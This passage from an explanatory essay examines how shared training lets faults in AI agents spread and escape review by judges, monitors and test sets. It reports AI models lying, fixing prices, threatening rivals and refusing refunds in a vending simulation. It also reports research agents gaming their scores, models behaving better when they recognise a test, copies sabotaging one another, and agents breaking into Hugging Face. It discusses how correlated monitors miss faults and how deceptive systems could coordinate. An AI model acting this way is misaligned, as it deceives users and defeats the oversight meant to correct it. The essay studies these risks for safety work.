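| Start | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 76% |
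| 3 | 92% | 8% | 86% |

Agreement therefore rises even as accuracy falls sharply. If the 60% had started with the correct answer, the same process would have raised accuracy to 92%. Consensus training amplifies the model's existing tendencies, so it helps overall if the model starts out right on enough questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on maths problems sorted by difficulty, it gained 45.4 percentage points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. They concluded that the model lacked the prior knowledge to learn as much from the harder problems.

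Later work has focused on cases where the majority is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a false but popular answer earns rewards and gains votes each round. It adds a check with an outside tool that can overturn the popular answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority label discards all the information in the minority answers, which may include the correct one.

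The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when the consensus is strong, and also uses negative labels, which mark answers as probably wrong. This should help when the vote is close, as in the table, but nine votes out of ten for 220 would probably pass any such threshold. An outside tool is a better safeguard against a shared error, if the tool doesn't make the same error. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have documented failures and collapses in this kind of training but lack a formal account of when the labels are reliable.

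Agents can remain different after consensus training. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) started with three copies of one model. The copies answered a question, read summaries of one another's answers and revised their own, and the majority final answer became the label. Each copy then trained only on its own first answers that matched the label, so the copies learned from different reasoning even though they shared the same labels. A second set of copies trained as critics, partly on cases where the first answer disagreed with the label and the revised answer matched it.

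Over five rounds of training, the accuracy of a group based on Microsoft's Phi-3 rose from 58.8% to 66.0% on a set of maths problems, and a group based on Mistral rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single model trained in a similar way stopped improving after one round and then got worse, which Subramaniam and colleagues attribute to the model settling on a narrow range of responses. The test had 500 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. The gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Training the agents on separate data preserved some useful variety in how they reasoned, but it would not protect them from a wrong label, because that label would be used to select examples for all of them.

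### Removing the training that caused the fault

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, had trained on business skills and on resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

Anderson writes that in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market where agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. He adds that these behaviours disappeared once the training was gone.

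Some of the misconduct remained in Opus 4.8. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. The model did not show the other misconduct Andon Labs had seen in earlier models, such as lying about refunds. Anthropic's system card says that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the earlier misconduct, but the card refers to Vending-Bench 2, a different version of the test, which may explain the discrepancy.

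The correction also seems to have had a drawback. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year. The table shows the final balances at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Anthropic attributes the lower balances to Opus 4.8 falling for more scams and negotiating worse deals. Andon Labs suggests that lost information also contributed at the Max setting, where Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. It therefore had to condense its records of earlier events more than twice as often and probably lost more details. The 27% drop at the High setting is therefore likely a better measure of how much the correction lowered balances.

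This was not a controlled experiment, because the two models also differed in other ways. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had also formed cartels and lied about refunds. A better test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in whether they had the suspect training. Still, Anthropic's finding is a good reason to look for a cause before adding a remedy. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, adding another model as a grader may teach agents to misbehave more subtly. Removing the training that rewards the behaviour avoids that risk. Anthropic is now trying to develop training that improves business skills without encouraging dishonesty.

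### Letting agents design the correction

For some faults, agents can now propose a retraining method, run it and check the results, which is much of the work of retraining. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early system that reduced failures such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human involvement. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested agents on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and inventing facts.

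For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, and shared their results on a forum. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor to retrain a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

A separate program scored each retrained model on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

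share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, but an ordinary average would give it 53%. This discourages methods that work only on one test.

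The leading method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The corrections worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also worked on nearly all the failures when tested in Petri, an open-source tool in which one model acts out new situations with the target and a judge scores the target's behaviour. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

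Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates the winner's performance.

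The check for side effects was fairly weak. A method failed only if its score on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions was so far below the original model's that their margins of error did not overlap. Because the tests were small, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was conclusive, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The tests shared the same prompts, so the real odds are less extreme, but the pattern still suggests a real decline. Anthropic's statement that the fixes did not degrade capabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

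Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent tested the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these methods became a reported result, but another copy of Opus 4.8 did the checking, so it may have missed some of the same things as the agents.

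The agents also tended to choose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers from cases where it had not given in to the user, and for power seeking, 95% relied on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Copies of one model can evidently make similar choices about how to repair a fault, as well as about invoices. The lack of variety did not noticeably lower their scores.

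In a further test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The agent could change only the training examples, and it had to address all ten failures together because fixing one can make another worse. After about 60 hours, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model to a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent was optimising for this score, so the 65% may somewhat overstate the model's alignment.

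These results are limited to faults that existing benchmarks measure, and benchmarks only approximate behaviour in real use. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### A lower failure rate that comes from recognising the test

A corrected model may behave better only when it suspects a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions. Covert actions became less common, but the models also became more aware that they were being tested.

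Suppose a model hides a mistake in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 10% of all others. If retraining leaves both rates unchanged but makes the model better at recognising tests, the model will hide fewer mistakes when tested.

| | Tests recognised | Measured failure rate | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20% | 8.2% | 10% |
| After retraining | 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

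The measured rate of covert actions falls by more than three-quarters, yet users would notice no difference. Comparing the tests that a model recognised as tests with those it didn't would help, but the two groups may contain different kinds of scenario. It is more informative to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the scenario the same. Without such evidence, a fall in covert actions doesn't show how much the model would improve in situations it takes to be real.

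One way developers can investigate this is to ask the model directly, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. Anthropic showed the model transcripts and asked how likely each was to be an artificial test. The model easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, which Anthropic found concerning. It had more trouble with tests that continued a real coding session using working tools. But most of the text in those tests came from the real session, which may have hidden the few artificial turns at the end. A deceptive model could also give false answers about what it recognised.

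The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern. Opus 4.8 could distinguish real data from artificial reproductions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. In one of the institute's sabotage tests, Opus 4.8 mentioned without prompting 26.3% of the time that it might be in a test, up from 21.7% for Opus 4.7.

Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model's behaviour changed modestly. This is better evidence than the model's own account because it changes the suspected cause directly. Its strength depends on how well the researchers identified the right activity, however, and the model may still have some awareness of being tested after the intervention.

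Developers can also reject any correction that increases the model's awareness. Chen and colleagues did this in their tests on larger models and on the early version of Opus 4.8, where they also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Checking for relapse and releasing the new version

A test with no errors after retraining puts only an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred runs without a mistake are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and it takes about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. The runs should include invoices with different layouts, currencies and wordings, since the model may have learned to handle only the invoices used in its retraining.

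The company should also retest the model whenever its developer trains it further, even on unrelated tasks. To check for side effects, the company can give the old and new versions the same ordinary work and look at every case where their answers differ. The correction has replaced one error with another if the retrained bookkeeping agent now leaves tax off invoices where it is due.

Releasing the new version to a few copies first limits the damage from any fault these tests miss, and keeping the old version lets developers restore it. Otherwise, a missed fault can reach every copy, as in Waymo's school-bus recall.

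## How shared training hides misalignment from checks

A company that has retrained an agent usually uses other models to check it, because people can't read everything an agent writes. These models may be copies of the agent, or may have been trained on much the same material. If they share the fault they are supposed to find, they will probably approve the agent, and the company will take their approval as evidence that the agent is sound.

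### Faults that every peer has

Comparing peers can't reveal misalignment they all share, just as it couldn't reveal the tax mistake all five agents made on invoice 4. Suppose every copy of a coding agent tends to rewrite any test its program fails. If one copy submits a program with rewritten tests and a second copy reviews it, the reviewer may find nothing to report, because it would have done the same.

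In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this monoculture collapse. They imagine a fraud-detection system with five agents that monitor transactions, analyse patterns, score risks, check compliance and write alerts. All five are fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters discover wording that the base model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud. The system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate because every agent agrees. The fraud continues until human auditors spot the pattern.

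Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer based on that report, says such a failure looks like successful corroboration. It suggests treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or new situations. Unanimity is usually a good sign, as it was for Kohli's panel of nine models. But if careful reviewers would normally differ on a question, perfect agreement suggests that the reviewers are not judging independently.

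### Five reviewers who all approve

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a hidden fault. Five reviewers examine the agent. If the fault is there, each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing it. All five approve the agent. Assume too that reviewers always approve a sound agent. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the agent has the fault despite the five approvals:

*P*(fault) = 0.1*M* / (0.1*M* + 0.9)

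Here *M* is the chance that all five reviewers miss a fault that is present, and 0.9 is the chance that the agent was sound from the start.

If the reviewers' misses are independent, *M* is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, and the remaining chance of a fault is about 0.03%. If they always miss together, *M* is 0.3 and the remaining chance is about 3.2%, which is 120 times as high. A single approval would leave the same 3.2% chance, so the other four approvals add no evidence.

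The table covers the cases between these two, assuming, as before, that on a fraction ρ of cases all the reviewers in effect share one attempt.

| Reviewers | All five miss the fault | Remaining chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.36% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 15% | 1.7% |
| Always miss together | 30% | 3.2% |
| Cannot recognise the fault at all | 100% | 10% |

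Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the remaining chance 13 times as high as with independent reviewers. In the last row, the chance is the same after the approvals as before them.

The assumption that sound agents always pass makes little difference. If each reviewer independently rejected a sound agent 10% of the time, the figure for independent reviewers would rise only from 0.03% to 0.05%. The assumption of a 30% miss rate is much weaker. A company would probably estimate that rate from faults it already knows about, and a reviewer that misses 30% of those might miss nearly all the faults it shares with the agent.

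### Judges that favour similar models

Many checks use a judge, a model that marks another model's answers. Goel and colleagues, who devised the CAPA measure of similarity, had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to each judge's.

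Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, but on the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. Similar models may also be more accurate, so the researchers controlled for accuracy and still found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

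A likely reason is that a judge model that has learned a false claim marks the same claim as correct in another model's answer. An answer key would solve this, but companies mostly use judges for questions that have no key.

Researchers measuring this kind of bias can easily mistake quality for favouritism. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's responses in pairs, 9,312 times. No model judged its own responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 16 percentage points more support than it gave the other families, while the Yi judge gave Yi responses slightly less than it gave the others. Qwen looked very biased and Yi looked fair because these figures also reflected quality. The other judges, too, rated Qwen's responses highly and Yi's poorly. Compared with how those judges rated the same responses, Qwen and Yi each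 favoured their own family by 7.6 points, Llama by 3.4 and Gemma by 8.4.

Familiarity may explain much of this. Each token of text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge as a token from other families, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. These models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

Studies of newer models give mixed results:

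- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) covers medical answers and a panel that includes Claude Opus 5. Every judge favoured its own model's answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did.
- In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), nine of twelve combinations of judge and related model showed favouritism of 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for responses from an old version of GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses but marked down that version of GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 slightly marked down its own.
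- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. GPT-5.4 gave its own descriptions a lower score (0.48) than Gemini gave them (0.58).
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares judges' ratings with human ratings of the same answers and finds no significant preference for any of the three model families that wrote them.

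Favouritism is therefore common but not universal, and a judge's model family is a poor guide to how strong its favouritism will be. A company has to test its own judge to know whether it is biased.

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Across a larger group of leading models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by weaker open models, hardly changed the correlation on this benchmark.

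Treating correlated votes as separate evidence can produce a false finding. In the same study, five open models, each prompted in two styles, acted as ten judges and compared two sets of responses. For 28% of the samples on one topic, the difference between the sets was significant in a test that counted every vote separately, but not in a test that counted each pair of responses once.

Even a different kind of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are a cheaper and faster way to mark work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training might be the cause, but so might unstated conventions in the rubric or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference marks. The data were not enough to tell these explanations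 apart.

### Judges related to the source of the training data

A judge can also be related to an agent through the agent's teacher. If GPT-4o writes the examples that train a small model and then judges that model's answers, it may reward habits that it taught. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write responses to 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on each set of responses, then had the teachers judge which student gave better answers to new questions.

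The score compares two judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and in 40% when Gemini judges. GPT-4o's student wins 50% on average, so GPT-4o gives it 20% more wins than that average. Gemini favours its own student by the same amount, so the score, which is the mean of the two excesses, is 20%.

The next table gives the scores for students based on Mistral-7B, with training data that came from the GPT and Gemini families.

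| Relation between the judge and the source of the data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learnt from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's habits passed through one student into the data for another, and the score hardly fell, so using an intermediary did little to avoid the problem. The score also rose steadily with the share of model-written examples in the training data, with no safe threshold. However, the effect was not universal, as scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero.

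Asking judges to watch for their own students would not help much. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their students' responses, they did about as well as random guessing. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the responses did carry recognisable traces, many of them stylistic. Rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

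The most successful remedy relied on outside judgements. Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already labelled to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students than it did their rivals. An adjustment based on a separate set of examples cut this bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the judge's prompt or paraphrasing the responses did not reduce it.

These experiments are indirect evidence about misalignment. A judge that favors its student's style hasn't necessarily missed anything dangerous, and the leakage score only compares judges with each other, so it can't show which one is wrong. The score does show that an undisclosed relationship between a judge and the model it grades can change the verdict, and buyers seldom know which models generated a product's training data.

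An auditor from the same model family doesn't fix the problem. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), one model audits another's verdicts on questions that include a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people prefer a certain answer. Auditors from the same family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to the cue. Which auditor from another family worked best depended on the type of cue.

### Test sets with the same blind spot

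A model can also pass on its blind spots by writing the test. Suppose a company asks a model to write 100 invoices and an answer key for testing bookkeeping agents. Ten of the invoices should show totals that already include tax. The faulty agent adds tax to such totals again, and the sound agent doesn't.

| Test | Faulty agent's score | Sound agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the ten invoices, with a correct key | 90% | 100% |
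| Leaves out invoices that already include tax | 100% | 100% |
| Includes them, but the key adds tax again | 100% | 90% |

A test writer without the information that totals can include tax will probably produce the second test. A writer with the same fault as the agent may produce the third, which ranks the faulty agent above the sound one. A company that used this test to choose between them, or to decide whether a correction had worked, would pick the faulty agent. The result is the same when the questions are correct but have no answer key, if the model that grades the answers has the fault.

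The same can happen in tests for misalignment. A model that doesn't regard rewriting a failed test as cheating is unlikely to write a scenario that tempts an agent to do so, and may pass an agent that does. Reid and colleagues recommend asking whether an assessment covers all the relevant cases, but a related model may have the same gap when it answers. Real incidents, complaints and records from people who do the work are a better way to find missing cases.

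Attempts to clean up a test can make it worse. Developers often keep an example only if enough judges agree on its label. Suppose the company uses the five agents as judges and requires four votes. It would discard all ten of the earlier questions that A, B and C got wrong and D and E got right, which are the only ones that could have revealed the fault. If all five judges had the fault, the company would keep those questions with wrong labels.

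### Whether advanced systems will be misaligned together

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger predicted that the most advanced AI systems would probably be so similar that they would either all be aligned or all be misaligned, to about the same degree.

His reasons are mainly economic. Training such a system will cost far more than running it, so the developer can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the system than to train a rival. Those that train their own will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be very expensive. Developers will then use the first systems to help build the next ones, which will tend to inherit the first systems' alignment. By the time more reckless developers can afford to train a system, theirs will be too far behind the leading ones to pose the greatest danger.

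If Hubinger is right, people could not count on an aligned system of similar ability to expose a misaligned one. He also doubted that a deceptive system would reveal itself early enough to warn people, because similar systems could wait and act together. It would therefore be critical that the first advanced system be aligned.

A critic replied that developers may use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models on different data for different jobs, and that alignment may depend on the fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly specifies which task it should do, without changing whether it is really trying to do what people want.

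Emergent misalignment is evidence against a strong version of that answer, because it shows that narrow fine-tuning can change more than which task a model performs. But the strongest results came from fine-tuning on consistently bad data, and ordinary fine-tuning may leave a model's general tendencies mostly unchanged, as Hubinger expected.

The critic also doubted that similar systems would cooperate easily. People are built alike and still fight, and even identical agents can clash if each wants something for itself. Anthropic's experiment in which copies sabotaged one another supports this, although copies of the newer Mythos 5 usually reached a truce.

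The critic argued that there would be warnings, because less capable systems would attempt deception and fail, or researchers would demonstrate the problem in the laboratory. Another participant compared the situation to a mutiny, in which the crew keeps quiet until it is strong enough to win. Part of the dispute was over what counts as a warning. Hubinger counted only real harm from a deployed system, while the critic also counted evidence from training. If laboratory evidence is enough to change what developers do, similar systems are less of a danger, because a demonstration in one is evidence about the others.

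Statistical research gives another reason to expect models to be similar. Beyond a certain size, larger neural networks tend to vary less in their predictions from one training run to another. But that research measured errors on test data, and nobody has shown how small the variation must be before models also share the same aims. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, but models can make the same mistake about chemistry without having the same aims.

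### Misalignment that appears only in certain situations

Agents can fail together even if none of them has a lasting hidden aim. Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in August 2026 that a situation that makes one agent misbehave is likely to make its copies misbehave too. He based this on the attack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well in an evaluation. A safety argument that relies on models having no consistent aim across situations would not cover such shared failures.

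Such a fault is hard to find before release. Suppose a trigger appears in one situation out of 10,000, and a company tests an agent in 1,000 situations drawn at random. There is a 90% chance that none of them contains the trigger. Testing five copies in the same 1,000 situations doesn't change that chance, but giving each copy 1,000 different situations lowers it to 61%. If thousands of copies later work in a code repository that contains the trigger, they may all encounter it on the same day.

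Anderson therefore recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. He considers correlated failures less dangerous than a coordinated plot, but thinks that AI companies underestimate them. His account of the incident is partly speculative. The agents that joined the attack had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the situation would have affected an agent that had not been doing so. The cause of the behaviour determines how many copies would do the same, and whether models from other families would too.

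### The case for similar agents and related judges

If every copy of a model has the same fault, a tester can find it in any copy. Suppose a company can run 1,000 tests, and each has a 1% chance of revealing a given fault in the model tested. If all its agents run on one model with one fault, the company will almost certainly find the fault, and one repair will fix every agent. If it uses five models, each with a different fault, and runs 200 tests on each, it has an 87% chance of finding a particular fault but only a 49% chance of finding all five.

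This argument is strong when the test can reveal the fault. After two collisions with the same pickup truck, Waymo corrected 444 vehicles with a single update. But if the only judge has the same fault as the agents, a thousand runs will reveal no more than one run would.

A related judge can also be more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3% of 400 pairs of responses from a general benchmark. A more varied panel of eleven, which added weaker open models, was right on 91.5%, and five of the weaker models alone were right on 70.5%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the varied panel did better than the three leading models, at 71.3% to 68.0%. The gap between those two panels was ten pairs or fewer on each dataset, so neither result settles which panel is more accurate.

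The choice depends on how many faults are shared. In the following invented example, a related judge shares a fifth of an agent's faults.

| Judge | Ordinary faults caught | Shared faults caught | All faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, related | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| Weaker, unrelated | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both, if their misses are independent within each column | 98% | 64% | 91% |

The related judge catches more faults overall, and still would until shared faults made up about 41% of the total. But the unrelated judge catches six times as many of the shared ones. A company that can afford both gets the best result, although it will have more false alarms to investigate. If it can afford only one, it needs to know how common and how harmful the shared faults are, and it can't learn that from the related judge.

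### Evidence that would decide between them

The most direct experiment would be to plant a known fault in several models and have related and unrelated judges look for it. The judges would need to be equally good at finding ordinary faults, or a difference in skill could be mistaken for an effect of relatedness. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a suitable comparison for a dental hygiene coach. It checks whether a judge favours the model from its own family by comparing it with a control judge from neither model's family. The test reports a bias only if the difference is in the predicted direction and its 95% interval excludes zero. The same design could measure missed faults instead of high marks. If related judges missed no more planted faults than the controls did, a company could reasonably choose the most accurate judge regardless of its family.

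Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so researchers could also use real failures that people discovered after release. They could give transcripts from before the discovery to judges whose training data did not mention the failure. If judges from the agent's own family approved these transcripts much more often than equally skilled judges from other families, that would be good evidence that shared training hides misalignment.

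To test Hubinger's prediction, researchers could fine-tune one base model for several unrelated jobs, then run the same alignment tests on each version and on other developers' models. Similar failures across all of them would support him, provided the tests weren't so hard that any model would fail. Failures that varied with the fine-tuning would support his critic. To test Anderson's argument, researchers could recreate a situation in which one agent misbehaved, separately put other copies of that agent and models from other families in it, and count how many did the same.

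## Whether to train agents alike or differently

If shared training can hide a fault from every check, an obvious remedy is to train the agents differently. Software engineers applied the same idea to human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions on the same input, and the majority output counts as correct. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

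### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities each wrote the software for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They had strict instructions not to discuss the work. Each of the 27 versions first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

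The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. One version from California failed on only 97 cases, and one from Virginia failed on 94 of the same cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

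The students had no contact, so they must have made the same mistakes independently. For example, a program can check whether three radar points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

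About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same place. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. Compilers and tests may also catch unusual mistakes more easily, leaving mostly the common ones. AI developers may face the same problem if they all test on similar benchmarks, because the remaining faults will be those the benchmarks miss.

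Supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had involved. The original paper claimed only, based on one problem, that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, and it did not say that the method was useless.

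### The same test with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

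The most common mistake was again in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

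Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. However, one program caused more than half of the failures, and leaving it out would have cut the single-program average to 173 without any voting. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because majority voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

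### Which differences change the errors

In 2021, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed in their settings, architecture (the design of the network), training objective or dataset. The more the training differed, the less the models' errors overlapped, and changing the objective or dataset reduced the overlap most. Two models that were each about 76.5% accurate reached 83.4% when combined.

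Models that differ only in their random starting weights still learn from the same examples, so they tend to pick up the same patterns. A different architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others. A different objective changes which answers training rewards, and different data can supply information that the other model never had. If no invoice in the training data shows a total that already includes tax, a new architecture won't supply that information.

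Current language models overlap far more in their data than those image classifiers did, and their errors correlate strongly even across companies, as earlier sections described. Even so, changing the model does more to vary the errors than changing how one model works. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompt. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. This was less than half the gain that would have been possible if failures were independent, and groups built from a single model achieved less than 30% of that possible gain.

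In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that decision-makers that share components tend to reject the same people. Sharing training data reliably made bad outcomes fall more often on the same individuals. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt for many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the method of adaptation. A company whose agents share a base model therefore has reason to test them for shared errors, but it can't predict how many there will be just from knowing that they share one.

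### What one dataset can guarantee

Separate data is expensive, so developers want to train varied models on a single dataset. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) examine when this is possible. Suppose several banks each use a model to decide whether to offer a loan, and an applicant needs only one offer. The developer must produce *k* models that are each accurate, and wants to avoid cases where all *k* misjudge the same applicant.

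The simplest method is to train each model on its own sample of data. If each model has a probability *q* of misjudging a particular applicant, all *k* models misjudge her with probability *q*^*k*. For three models and a *q* of 5%, that probability is one in 8,000, but the method takes three times as much data.

The main theorem is about models that train on the same data with different random choices, such as their starting weights. It requires a training method that is stable in a particular way. If the developer keeps the random choices fixed and draws a new sample from the same source, the model's answer about this applicant must change with a probability of at most ρ. (In this formula, ρ measures instability, not the correlation between errors.) If *q* is below one half, then with a probability of at least 1 − √ρ the developer draws a dataset for which

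*P*(all *k* models are wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)^*k*

With *q* at 5% and ρ at 1%, the limit for three models is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets.

Stability produces variety because, if a change of dataset hardly affects the answers, most errors must come from the random choices, which are made afresh for each model. But this much stability takes a great deal of data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that splitting a larger dataset is usually better unless the developer needs stability for another reason.

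They also prove that no training method can make up for missing information. Suppose one good applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that looks unusual on paper. A dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject the group's members. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls to 0.7%. Training fifty models instead of three on the same examples doesn't change that chance.

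A shared base model adds a similar risk. Suppose half of all possible base models lead to a 1% error rate on some kind of case and the other half lead to 19%. The average is 10%, so three agents with separately chosen bases would all fail together 0.1% of the time. With one shared base, that rises to 0.34%, because a bad choice affects all three.

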